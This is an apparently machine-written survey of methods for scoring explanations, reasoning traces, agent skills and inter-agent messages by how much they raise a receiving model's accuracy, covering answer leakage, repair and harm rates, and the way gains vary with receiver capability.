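# Choosing the receiving model when usefulness is scored by another model's performance gain

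## Scoring an artefact by what it does for another model

Language models write explanations of their decisions, reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its answer) and instructions for carrying out tasks. These texts should help their readers, and one way to test whether they do is to give them to a second model and measure how much its performance improves. Researchers first used this idea to test explanations, with people as the readers and later with small trained models. They now also apply it to reasoning traces and to instruction files for AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps.

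### The measurement and its terms

The artefact is the text being tested, the sender is the model that wrote it, and the receiver is the model that gets it. Suppose a sender writes a worked solution to each of 100 mathematics problems. The receiver first attempts the problems without the solutions and gets 60 right, so its baseline accuracy is 60%. It then attempts the same problems with the matching solution in each prompt and gets 75 right, so its aided accuracy is 75%. The gain is the difference, 15 percentage points. This method grades only the receiver's answers, not the solutions.

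Alone, the receiver failed 40 of the 100 problems. That 40% is its headroom, the most it could gain. Sorting the problems by both attempts gives four groups:

| | Right with the artefact | Wrong with the artefact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right alone (60) | 55 | 5 |
| Wrong alone (40) | 20 | 20 |

The repair rate is the share of the receiver's failures that the artefact turns into successes, here 20 of 40, or 50%. The harm rate is the share of its successes that the artefact spoils, here 5 of 60, or about 8%. Real gains also combine repairs and harms. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), one receiver's gain of 9.2 points was the net of 14.4% of questions fixed and 5.2% spoiled. Some of these changes are noise because a language model can answer the same question differently on two attempts, so careful researchers run each condition several times.

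### What people want the scores for

One attraction is that the score does not depend on how well the artefact reads. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could judge usefulness by reading alone. Their artefacts were skills, which are reusable files of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a kind of task. They showed GPT-5.4 151 pairs of skills whose gains they had already measured and asked which skill in each pair would give better performance. It was right 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. Where the gains differed by at least five points, it usually picked the worse skill and was right only 15.8% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 73.8% with a rubric that favoured concrete failure mechanisms, specific actions and warnings about risky steps. But the rubric was itself derived from measured gains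 and tested on the same 151 pairs, so it can't yet replace measurement.

Another use is checking whether a weaker model can follow a stronger one's reasoning, which matters when a cheap model monitors an expensive one or a small model is trained on a large model's traces. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small receivers 84,396 traces from 12 senders, cutting each trace off at many points and averaging the receivers' accuracy over all the cuts. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate sender, at 81%, but its traces ranked 11th of 12 in how much they helped the receivers. Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. Across senders, accuracy and helpfulness had a weak negative correlation (−0.39), so a sender's accuracy is a poor guide to whether other models can use its reasoning.

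Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million skills in public collections, with no standard way to tell which of them help. They ran 87 agent tasks with and without expert-written skills on 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. With the skills, the average pass rate rose by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%.

### Help in the prompt, help in training

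In the running case, the worked solutions sit in the prompt and the receiver's weights don't change. An experimenter can instead adjust the weights by training the receiver on the solutions, then test it on new problems without the solutions in the prompt. The resulting gain measures what the receiver learned, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could follow the text. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that training on traces from the reasoning model R1 raised accuracy the most, but that people rated those traces the least comprehensible and the most frustrating to read.

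Artefacts also differ in how many tasks they serve. A worked solution belongs to one problem, so the test has to use the very problem that the sender has already worked through. A skill covers a class of problems, and the test can use members of the class that played no part in writing it. Huang and colleagues split each set of tasks in half. The receiver's attempts at one half supplied the experience from which a sender wrote the skill, and the gain came from the other half:

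gain = performance on held-out tasks with the skill − performance on the same tasks without it

### Origin in the evaluation of explanations

The measurement began as a test taken by people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed "forward simulation", in which a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The task in the running case was to solve a problem rather than predict a model, but the logic is the same, and a good explanation should improve the person's predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that this design is flawed because many explanations reveal the output. LIME, a widely used method that marks the words behind a decision, also supplies a predicted probability, which gives away the output the person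 is supposed to predict.

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) replaced the human reader with a model. An explainer selected a few words from a text, and a second model, called the layperson, had to recover a classifier's verdict from those words. Treviso and Martins deliberately made the layperson a simple linear model because a more powerful one "could potentially do well even with bad explanations". The concern that a score depends on its receiver is therefore as old as this kind of automated test. However, the layperson still saw the message at test time, so the explainer could send the verdict in code. For example, it could pass along a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The layperson would then score perfectly, even though the message revealed nothing about why the classifier decided as it did.

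Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations*, first circulated in 2020, prevented that by changing when the receiver sees the explanation. Their example is graduate admissions. An applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions on them, perhaps with the committee's reasons attached, and then has to predict decisions on new applications that come with no reasons. Reasons that carry information about the criteria should improve those predictions, but a reason that only restates the decision adds nothing, because the applicant already had the decision.

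Pruthi and colleagues used a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. They trained student models on its labels, some with highlighted words as explanations and some without, then had them predict its labels on unseen reviews with no highlights. With 1,000 training reviews, one student matched the classifier 91.5% of the time without explanations and 93.9% with highlights drawn from the classifier's attention weights. They also tested rigged explanations, which highlighted the opening words of a review for a positive label and the words just after them for a negative one. These would earn a perfect score under Treviso and Martins's rules, but they lowered the student's agreement with the classifier to 82.8%.

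The rule did not work equally well with every student. A weaker student of an older design, with 4,000 training reviews, scored 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with randomly chosen highlights, 77.4% with the cheat and 78.1% with the attention highlights. Most of the apparent benefit for that student came from having any highlights at all. Pruthi and colleagues found moderate to high agreement between students on which explanation methods were best, but warned that another student might favour other explanations and advised averaging over a varied set of students.

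Others built on the design. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, used the score as a training target, adjusting the explainer so that its students learned better. Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023), in *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, added a stricter control by comparing two students with identical starting weights, one trained with explanations and one without, over 25 repetitions. Most recent work has gone back to showing the artefact at test time, because a large language model can use a text in its prompt without training. This brings back the problem that Pruthi and colleagues avoided by withholding the artefact at test time.

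### Answer leakage and the guards against it

Answer leakage occurs when the artefact contains the answer, so that the receiver can copy it without using the reasoning. If every worked solution in the running case ends with its result, a receiver that cannot do algebra will still do well. Roytburg and colleagues give the extreme case of a trace that consists of the sentence "the answer is 5", which is short and has no repetition but contains no reasoning.

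*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a gain can come from copying. Its four receivers alone solved between 16% and 46% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. When they were given complete traces from stronger senders, their accuracy was on average within 0.2 points of the senders', so a score of this kind mostly reflects whether the sender got the problem right.

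Showing the receiver only part of the trace is one guard against copying. Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten pieces and revealed them one at a time. When the receiver had to answer at once, 94.5% of its first correct answers on the AIME came at or after the point where the trace stated the result, which looks like copying. When it could continue reasoning for itself, 88% came before that point. The receivers could solve a fair share of the problems unaided, so some of those early successes may owe nothing to the trace, and a partial trace still needs a no-trace baseline. Copying also matters less on some tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer, even when the receiver had to answer at once.

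A stricter version drops every part of a trace in which the answer has already appeared. Roytburg and colleagues re-scored their senders this way and got a ranking close to the original, with an average correlation of 0.84, so leaked answers had not produced most of their result.

In the human study *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's classification from an explanation while the experimenters hid the classification itself. Withholding the answer is harder when the explanation is written in prose, because the text can reveal it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, so discarding every leaking explanation would leave very little to test. Instead, they sorted the explanations, counting one as leaking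 if a receiver could name the answer from it without seeing the question. They then computed the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and averaged the two figures with equal weight. Pruthi and colleagues objected that this average can still be high when all explanations but one leak trivially.

Hiding the answer can create a new way for it to leak. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied a test in which receivers predict a classifier's labels after the experimenter has replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". They added a dummy explanation that only named the class. It beat every genuine explanation method because it told the receiver what Class_0 stood for. They recommend including such a dummy in any test of this kind. It takes little effort to add, and if a real artefact cannot beat it, the test gives very little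 evidence that the artefact is useful.

The safeguard closest to Pruthi and colleagues' rule is to test the receiver on a fresh task. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed a receiver one patient's profile, a model's diagnosis and, in one of two conditions, the model's explanation. The receiver then predicted the model's diagnosis for a similar patient. It saw the original diagnosis in both conditions, so copying it could not produce a gain. Across 18 explaining models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised the receiver's accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Skills need the same separation between what the author knew and what the test covers. To keep skills from becoming what they call "a hidden answer key", Li and colleagues drew on skills written independently of their benchmark and rejected submissions whose skills contained file names, special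 numbers or expected outputs from the test tasks.

Leakage can also do harm earlier, through training data. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared students trained on traces from a sender that could see the answer with students trained on traces from a sender that could not. The sender that could see the answer tended to state it early and then write reasoning that led to it. On problems that both students finished, the student trained on those traces scored 9.5 points lower for one model and 21.1 points lower for a smaller one. The drop came mainly from how the instructions told the sender to use the answer, and it nearly disappeared when the sender stopped putting the answer first.

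### The receiver is the measuring instrument

Even with leakage under control, the gain depends on both the artefact and the receiver. Huang and colleagues gave six receivers the same spreadsheet skill, which added 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. Another skill lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points but modestly helped some of the other receivers. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak receivers predict those models' behaviour but misled strong ones. It is therefore not obvious that gains measured with different receivers reflect a single quantity.

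In the running case, the original receiver gained 15 points from the 100 worked solutions. Given the same solutions, a much smaller receiver might go from 10 right to only 12 because it cannot follow them, and a much stronger one from 96 to only 97 because it hardly needs them. Both of these receivers lie outside the artefact's capability window, which is the range of receiver capability over which it gives a clear gain.

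If a second sender writes longer, more elementary solutions, the small receiver rises to 30 correct answers and the strong one falls to 93. The long solutions are better for the small receiver and the short ones are better for the strong receiver, which is called a crossover. When ten senders write solutions, rank stability is the extent to which different receivers put those solutions in the same order. An experimenter who doubts that any single receiver is a sufficient test can use a receiver panel, a fixed set of receivers whose scores are reported together or combined.

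Receivers can also change over time. Many are hosted models, which a company runs on its own servers and may update without notice. If a new set of solutions produces a larger gain in June than an old set did in January, the solutions or the receiver may have improved. To tell the two apart, the experimenter keeps one old set unchanged as an anchor artefact and rescores it each time.

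## How a receiver's gain divides into room to improve, repair and harm

In the running example, the worked solutions added 15 points for the original receiver, 2 for a much weaker one and 1 for a much stronger one. A formula shows whether a gain is small because the receiver had little room to improve, because the solutions repaired few of its wrong answers, or because they spoiled many of its right ones.

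### The gain identity

Write p for the receiver's baseline accuracy, r for its repair rate and h for its harm rate. Alone, the receiver solves a share p of the tasks. With the artefact, it keeps all of those except the share h that the artefact spoils, and it adds a share r of the 1 − p that it used to fail:

aided accuracy = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting the baseline accuracy p leaves

gain = (1 − p)r − ph

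A receiver's gain is its headroom (1 − p) times its repair rate r, minus its baseline accuracy p times its harm rate h. For the original receiver, p is 0.60, r is 0.50 and h is 5/60. Repairs add 20 points and harms subtract 5, so the gain is 15 points.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls this an exact accounting identity. It holds for any set of tasks that a receiver attempts with and without help, so no experiment could refute it. Calculating the repair and harm rates requires results for each task, because total scores don't determine them. Reitich's example is a published test in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. Those totals fit 8 harms and no repairs, 17 harms and 9 repairs, or anything in between. Since 9 of GPT-4's initial answers were wrong, its repair rate could have been anything from 0 to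 100%.

Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even point. An artefact helps only if

r > h × p/(1 − p)

At a baseline accuracy of 75%, the receiver improves overall only if the repair rate is more than 3 times the harm rate. At 95%, the repair rate must be more than 19 times the harm rate, so a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5%, lowers accuracy even if the artefact repairs every failure.

Reitich also shows experimentally how far the two rates can move. Two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with the other's worked solutions in the prompt. Mistral solved 34.6% alone. Llama's solutions repaired 263 of its 327 failures and spoiled 10 of its 173 successes, raising Mistral's score to 85.2%. Llama solved 83.8% alone. Mistral's solutions repaired 32 of its 81 failures but spoiled 114 of its 419 successes, lowering Llama's score to 67.4%.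 Even repairing all 81 failures would not have offset the 114 lost successes. Reitich concludes that the rates describe the combination of sender, receiver, prompt and tasks, and are not fixed properties of a model.

Part of a measured harm rate may also come from causes other than the artefact. In another of Reitich's tests, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. Revision alone broke 28 of them, and revision with a helper text from Mistral broke 100. Anyone who compared only the original programs with the helped revisions would attribute all 100 failures to the helper. A control condition in which the receiver tries again without the artefact avoids that mistake.

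### Three receivers and a capability window

Suppose three invented receivers attempt the same tasks with the same artefact:

| Receiver | Baseline accuracy (p) | Repair rate (r) | Harm rate (h) | Points from repairs | Points lost to harm | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 5% | 10% | 2% | 9.5 | 0.1 | +9.4 |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 5% | 30.0 | 2.5 | +27.5 |
| Strong | 95% | 70% | 2% | 3.5 | 1.9 | +1.6 |

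The strong receiver has the highest repair rate but the smallest gain, because it has only 5 points of headroom. Harm also matters more for the strong receiver. Its harm rate is the same as the weak receiver's, but harm cancels more than half of its gain from repairs, while the weak receiver loses only a tenth of a point. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), which covers models that correct their own answers, describes this as a base-rate effect, in which a small harm rate at high accuracy applies to a large pool of correct answers and can cancel a much larger repair rate.

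Two receivers with the same baseline accuracy and repair rate can still gain different amounts if one is harmed more. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to write short hints that point a larger model to the relevant part of an image without giving the answer. On one set of image questions, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a baseline accuracy of about 77%, and the hints repaired about 34% of each model's failures. But the hints also made 8.7% of Opus's correct answers wrong, compared with 3.5% of Gemini's, so Opus gained only 1.1 percentage points while Gemini gained 5.1. Judged by gain alone, the hints would seem almost useless to Opus, even though they repaired about a third of its failures.

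The middling receiver's large gain is an example of a capability window, and the identity shows what produces one. If we ignore harm, the gain is the headroom times the repair rate, or (1 − p)r. If the repair rate equalled the baseline accuracy, the gain would be p(1 − p), which is 9 points at a baseline of 10%, 25 points at 50% and 9 points at 90%. More generally, the gain grows with capability only while the repair rate rises proportionally faster than the headroom shrinks. Going from a baseline of 50% to 60% cuts the headroom from 50 points to 40, so a repair rate of 40% would have to rise above 50% for the gain to increase. When an artefact needs a more capable reader, the window is at a higher baseline. For example, if the repair rate equalled p², the gain would peak at a baseline of 67%.

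The lower edge of the window depends on the assumption that weak receivers repair a smaller share of their failures. If every receiver had the same repair rate, the weakest would gain the most, and the gain would fall steadily as receivers got stronger. Answer leakage can produce this pattern, as it did with the complete traces in *Reasoning that Travels*, because a receiver needs little skill to copy an answer.

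Hou and colleagues' results also include a range of baselines over which the repair rate is nearly flat, with hints that don't state the answer. Six receivers had baselines between 63% and 77% on the same image questions. Five of them repaired between 27% and 35% of their failures, with no steady rise from weaker to stronger, while GPT-5.2 repaired 50%. None of the six was weak, so these figures don't show what happens at lower baselines. The hint writer had also trained on the errors of three of the six.

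The upper edge is harder to remove, because headroom shrinks to zero as baseline accuracy approaches 100%. Harm lowers that edge. If the repair rate stays at 50% and the harm rate at 5%, the gain turns negative once the baseline passes 91%. The tasks a strong receiver still fails may also be the hardest ones, in which case its repair rate would fall as its headroom shrinks.

Harder tasks can give a strong receiver more room to improve. GPT-5.2 gained 0.9 points from Hou and colleagues' hints on an easier benchmark and 6.2 points on a harder one, where it had more failures to repair. Repair and harm rates estimated on one set of tasks may not hold on another. Reitich estimated a single repair rate and a single harm rate from arithmetic problems spanning five nesting depths. Predictions from these rates were within about 0.8 points of the aided accuracy on new problems with the same mix of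 depths, but were off by 7.1 points on average when the test contained only one depth.

### What the sender has to offer

A repair rate combines how often the sender had something right that the receiver lacked with how often the receiver used it. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately in debate, where several models answer a question independently, read one another's full responses and then answer again. The artefact here is another model's response.

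The study used matched panels of three models. The mixed panel had two copies of the receiver and one copy of the sender. A control panel of three receivers showed how much the receiver's accuracy changed when it read only its own copies' responses and tried again. A panel of three senders gave the sender's accuracy on the same problems. The gain is the receivers' improvement after the first exchange in the mixed panel minus the improvement in the control panel, so it excludes the effect of simply having a second attempt.

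Nilayam and colleagues ran this design on nine combinations of receiver, sender and task, which they call directions. Six used 262 hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark, and three used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For each direction they recorded the sender's advantage and reception. The sender's advantage is its accuracy minus the receiver's. Reception is the probability that a receiver corrects its answer, given that it was wrong at first and the sender was right.

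| Receiver | Sender | Task | Sender's advantage (points) | Reception | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | MATH | −9.7 | 14.7% | +1.0 |
| Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | GSM8K | −4.8 | 36.9% | +0.6 |
| Gemini-Flash | GPT-4.1 | MATH | −3.5 | 32.5% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini-Flash | MATH | +3.5 | 83.3% | +4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH | +4.3 | 83.1% | +4.8 |
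| Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | GSM8K | +4.8 | 78.5% | +3.6 |
| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH | +14.7 | 63.0% | +11.1 |
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | GSM8K | +23.3 | 17.9% | +5.0 |
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH | +36.0 | 71.0% | +28.2 |

Where the sender was weaker than the receiver, the gain averaged 0.5 points. Where it was stronger, the gain averaged 9.6. Nilayam and colleagues summarise the pattern as

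gain ≈ κ × advantage × reception

where κ is a fitted constant and a negative advantage counts as zero. The product accounts for nearly all the variation in gain across the nine directions (R² = 0.995). The advantage alone accounts for less (R² = 0.776).

That fit is less impressive than it looks, and Nilayam and colleagues warn that it is "partly structurally induced". The gain identity shows why. Let S be the share of tasks that the receiver fails and the sender solves, and T the share that the receiver solves and the sender fails. The sender's advantage is S − T. If the sender solves nearly everything the receiver solves, T is close to zero and the advantage is close to S. Advantage times reception is then roughly the share of all tasks that the receiver repaired after a correct answer from the sender. When there is little harm, those repairs make up most of the gain, so the two sides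 of the formula measure almost the same thing on the same answers.

The contrast between 0.995 and 0.776 also depends on a single direction, in which Llama-1B had a much stronger sender but rarely used the sender's correct answers, so it gained far less than the advantage alone would suggest. That direction was run once on only 100 problems, and its reception figure is based on 56 cases. When Nilayam and colleagues removed it, the advantage alone reached an R² of 0.9925, compared with 0.9951 for the product.

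They therefore added a test on two directions that had played no part in the fit. Qwen-7B, which solved 58.7% of the MATH problems alone, received help from Gemma-3-12B, with an advantage of 9.12 points, and from GPT-OSS-120B, with an advantage of 21.50. Its reception was 62.16% with Gemma and 60.35% with GPT-OSS. To predict the gain with GPT-OSS, they used the reception they had measured with Gemma. The fitted line has a slope of 1.088 and also a constant of about 0.6 points, which the short formula omits:

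0.6 + 1.088 × 21.50 × 0.6216 ≈ 15.14 points

The observed gain was 16.92 points. The reverse prediction, for Gemma from the reception with GPT-OSS, was 6.59 points, and the observed gain was 7.89. Both predictions were somewhat low but close.

This is good evidence that a given receiver gains more from a sender with a larger advantage, but weaker evidence that reception improves the prediction. A line fitted to the nine directions using only the advantage predicts gains of about 13.9 and 6.2 points for the two new directions, slightly worse than the product's predictions. Fitted without the Llama-1B direction, the line predicts about 17.1 and 7.7, which are closer to the observed gains than the product's predictions. Reception varied little among the more capable receivers with stronger senders, so it could explain little of the difference in their gains. It mainly helps account for a receiver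 like Llama-1B, which has plenty of headroom and a better-informed sender but uses little of the help.

Qwen-7B's headroom and reception barely differed between the two senders, but its repair rate was 25% with Gemma and 43% with GPT-OSS. A repair rate measured with one sender's artefacts therefore can't be assumed to hold for another's.

Reception can also be high when the gain is close to zero. Nilayam and colleagues gave Qwen-7B's responses to Gemma-3-12B on 300 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. Qwen was 10.78 points less accurate than Gemma. When Gemma was wrong and Qwen was right, Gemma corrected itself 62.5% of the time, but its overall accuracy rose by only 1.17 points (95% interval −2.61 to 4.95).

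Repairs and harms nearly cancelled. Gemma was wrong and Qwen right on 10.7% of the questions, and Gemma's corrections on those questions raised its score by 6.7 points. Gemma was right and Qwen wrong on 21.8%, and Gemma abandoned its correct answer in 23.7% of those cases, which lowered its score by 5.2 points. With the same two models on the MATH problems, reception was only 14.7% and there was little harm, yet the gain was similar, at 1.0 points. A gain near zero can mean that the receiver ignored the artefact or that it followed both good and bad advice, and only the separate rates distinguish the two.

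### Gain minus protocol tax

Unlike a sender's response in debate, many artefacts contain no answer that an experimenter can mark right or wrong, and their form may matter as much as their content. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, studied messages between agents that share a task. The sender sees a broad context, such as a code repository and a record of earlier failures. The receiver sees only a local part of that context and has to choose the next step. A step counts as correct if the receiver names both the right target, such as a file or a tool, and the right action, such as editing the file.

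Xie and colleagues divide the value of a message into two parts:

value = receiver gain − protocol tax

Their "value" is the fall in the receiver's error when it sees the message, which corresponds to the measured gain in the earlier formulas. Their "receiver gain" is the fall in error that the best possible reader with the same limits as the receiver would achieve. The protocol tax is how much the message widens the gap in error between the actual receiver and that best reader.

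Suppose a message cuts the best reader's error from 30% to 10% and the actual receiver's error from 35% to 22%. The best reader's gain is 20 points. The actual receiver's gap to the best reader grows from 5 points to 12, so the tax is 7 points. The value is 20 − 7 = 13 points, which matches the actual receiver's fall from 35% to 22%. This too is an identity, so it holds for any numbers. The tax is negative if a message brings the receiver closer to the best reader.

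The tax covers every way the receiver makes worse use of a message than it could, including missed repairs, whereas harm covers only correct answers that the receiver loses. Xie and colleagues list extra text to work through, irrelevant content and awkward formatting as possible causes of the tax. To test formatting, they replaced a message's plain field names and action words with indirect labels while keeping its recommendation the same. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points on a customer-service benchmark, 6 points on ContextBench, a code benchmark, and 3.5 points on a tool-use benchmark. It did not change on BFCL, which tests function calls. They also prove that a message can contain everything needed for the right decision and still be unusable by a particular receiver.

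More information can also leave the receiver worse off. On ContextBench, Qwen3.5-9B chose the right step 63.3% of the time with only its local view and 77.5% with a short message from a larger model. With the sender's full context, its accuracy fell to 29.4%. On BFCL, it was right on 98 of 100 steps alone, so the message could repair only two failures. The message repaired one and spoiled 24 correct steps. In a similar case from the tool-use benchmark, a user asked for the current temperature, and the receiver correctly picked the weather tool on its own. When the sender's message said that the tool had already run and directed the receiver to read the stored messages instead, the receiver followed that instruction.

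The tax is hard to measure because nobody can observe the best possible reader. An experiment measures the value of a message, and many combinations of receiver gain and tax would give the same value. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their practical estimates mix the two. In one test of their rule for deciding when to send a message, removing the tax term changed none of its 300 decisions. The division is useful for thinking about why good content can fail to help, but researchers cannot yet measure the two parts separately.

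### Three places where help gets lost

Xie and colleagues also trace where useful information drops out between the sender and the receiver's final action. They model the receiver as working in two steps: it first forms an internal picture of what needs doing, then acts on that picture. Information about the right decision can then disappear at three points:

- Externalisation loss is what the sender knows but leaves out of the message.
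- Absorption loss is what the message contains but the receiver fails to take in.
- Action-closure loss is what the receiver takes in but does not turn into the right action.

They define these losses precisely using mutual information, a measure in bits of how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the sender's context holds 2.0 bits about the right decision beyond what the receiver can already see. Of those, the message holds 1.6 bits, the receiver's internal picture 1.2 and its action 0.9. The losses are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 bits, for a total of 1.1. None can be negative, because processing a text cannot add information about the right decision that the text did not contain.

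A low gain alone is not enough to tell which of these losses caused it. If two receivers each get a fresh message, one may do worse because its message was worse. Xie and colleagues rule this out by replaying one saved set of messages to every receiver. The information in a receiver's action equals the information in the message minus the absorption and action-closure losses. When two receivers have the same message and the same local view, the information in the message is identical for both and cancels when their results are subtracted. Any remaining difference comes from the receivers. Replay does not show how much a better message would have helped, because the sender's omissions still limit both receivers.

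They replayed messages from DeepSeek-V3.1 to eight receivers on ContextBench:

| Receiver | Right target | Right action, given the right target | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 98.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8% | 98.9% | 72.8% |
| GLM-5 | 74.1% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 61.3% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The four receivers not in the table scored between 68.5% and 71.4%. GLM-5 named the right target more often than any other receiver but came second to last because it often chose the wrong action. Xie and colleagues ran a separate replay with messages from GPT-5.4. Among answers that their software could read and that named the right target, GLM-5 still chose the wrong action 44.5% of the time and MiniMax-M2.5 94% of the time, so the errors were not merely a problem with reading the answers.

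It is less clear whether those actions were mistakes. In one replayed case, the message recommended editing a particular file to fix a bug. Qwen3.5-9B replied with an edit, which the scoring rule counted as correct. GLM-5 named the same file but read it first, and its reply gave the need to examine the current code before making the fix as the reason. Many programmers would do the same, but the rule scored a single step, for which the correct action was an edit. Some of the apparent action-closure loss may therefore be caution that would not have lowered performance over a whole task.

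The same rule can inflate a gain. On 96 software-repair steps, Qwen3.5-9B scored zero without a message. It named the right file about 90% of the time, but it chose to read files or run tests where the rule required edits. With a message from a larger model, it scored 52%. Since it could already find most of the files, most of that 52-point gain must have come from choosing different actions. Replay also yields aided accuracy, which includes steps that a receiver would have got right without any message. Calculating the gain requires running each receiver on the same steps without the message, and the paired results also give its repair and harm rates.

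## Receivers too weak to use help and receivers too strong to need it

Under the gain identity, a capability window appears only if weak receivers fix a smaller share of their failures than stronger ones do. Most of the evidence on this comes from skills, because several groups have given skills to many receivers with widely different baselines. The results look like a window in some domains and the reverse in others, and receivers with nearly the same baseline often gain very different amounts.

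### Six receivers in five domains

Huang and colleagues tested six receivers on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench), software repair (SWE-bench Verified), web search (SEAL-0) and function calling (BFCL-v4). For each receiver and domain, five senders each wrote a skill of at most 3,000 characters from the receiver's practice attempts. Performance rose in 75% of the 150 combinations of sender, receiver and domain, and fell in 25%. Losses were least common on spreadsheet editing and software repair, at 13%, and most common on household tasks, at 47%.

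The table gives each receiver's baseline accuracy and its average gain over the five senders' skills in three of the domains:

| Receiver | ALFWorld baseline | ALFWorld gain | SpreadsheetBench baseline | SpreadsheetBench gain | SEAL-0 baseline | SEAL-0 gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.1% | −1.69 | 13.7% | +1.46 | 33.8% | +3.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52.0% | −1.59 | 25.0% | +3.90 | 14.9% | +5.32 |
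| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.2% | +2.84 | 29.3% | +2.40 | 45.3% | −0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 57.2% | −1.34 | 23.8% | +1.50 | 40.6% | +2.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.7% | +4.93 | 37.2% | +9.66 | 51.2% | +4.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6% | −0.15 | 35.8% | +2.90 | 56.0% | −1.04 |

On ALFWorld, the weakest and strongest receivers both lost points, but the receivers in between did not all gain. The weakest lost 1.69 points, and the strongest, with a baseline of 88%, lost 0.15. GPT-5.4 gained 4.93 points from a baseline of 69%. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both started at about 52%, but GPT-5.4-mini gained 2.84 points and Flash-Lite lost 1.59. All five skills helped GPT-5.4-mini and four of the five hurt Flash-Lite, so a single bad skill can't explain the difference. An unlucky baseline measurement could explain part of it, because all five gains for a receiver are measured against the same baseline.

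On SEAL-0, Flash-Lite had by far the lowest baseline, 15%, and gained the most, which is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if weak receivers couldn't use help. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest baseline, 56%, and lost about a point, even though it had room to gain 44.

These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the receiver, because the senders wrote each receiver's skills from that receiver's own attempts, and so no two receivers had the same skills. A weak receiver fails more of its practice tasks, so the sender may have less to work from. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues varied the share of successful attempts that a sender saw, and the skills written from failures alone were consistently the worst. A weak receiver's small gain could therefore come from a poor skill rather than from difficulty using it.

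### The same skill for every receiver

To separate the two, Huang and colleagues gave all six receivers the same two spreadsheet skills. GPT-5.4-mini wrote both, one from GPT-5.4's attempts and the other from Qwen3.5-9B's. The skill from GPT-5.4's attempts, mentioned earlier, added 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B, and the other four receivers' gains fell between those.

Both receivers had more than 60 points of headroom, so Gemini's higher baseline (36%, against 24% for Qwen3.5-35B) does not show that it needed less help. GPT-5.4, whose baseline was slightly higher than Gemini's, gained 9.0 points from the same skill in the main experiment.

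The choice of skill made just as much difference. The skill from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points, leaving it 11 points below its score with the other skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 1.8 points was an improvement on the main experiment, where it lost 2.7 points with the skill that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from Gemini's own attempts. The skills evidently caused some of what looked like a poor response to help in the main experiment.

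Huang and colleagues also examined how skills changed the way two receivers worked. Without a skill, GPT-5.4 often wrote spreadsheet formulas as its answers. With one, it more often calculated the result in Python and stored the value, a more reliable method that it could already use. Without a skill, Qwen3.5-9B tended to load a table, change it and write the whole thing out again, a crude method that it could manage. With one, it followed the advice and more often edited the workbook in place. This is a better method because it preserves the layout, but it takes more complicated code that Qwen3.5-9B often couldn't get right, so it made more mistakes.

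### Skills written for stronger models

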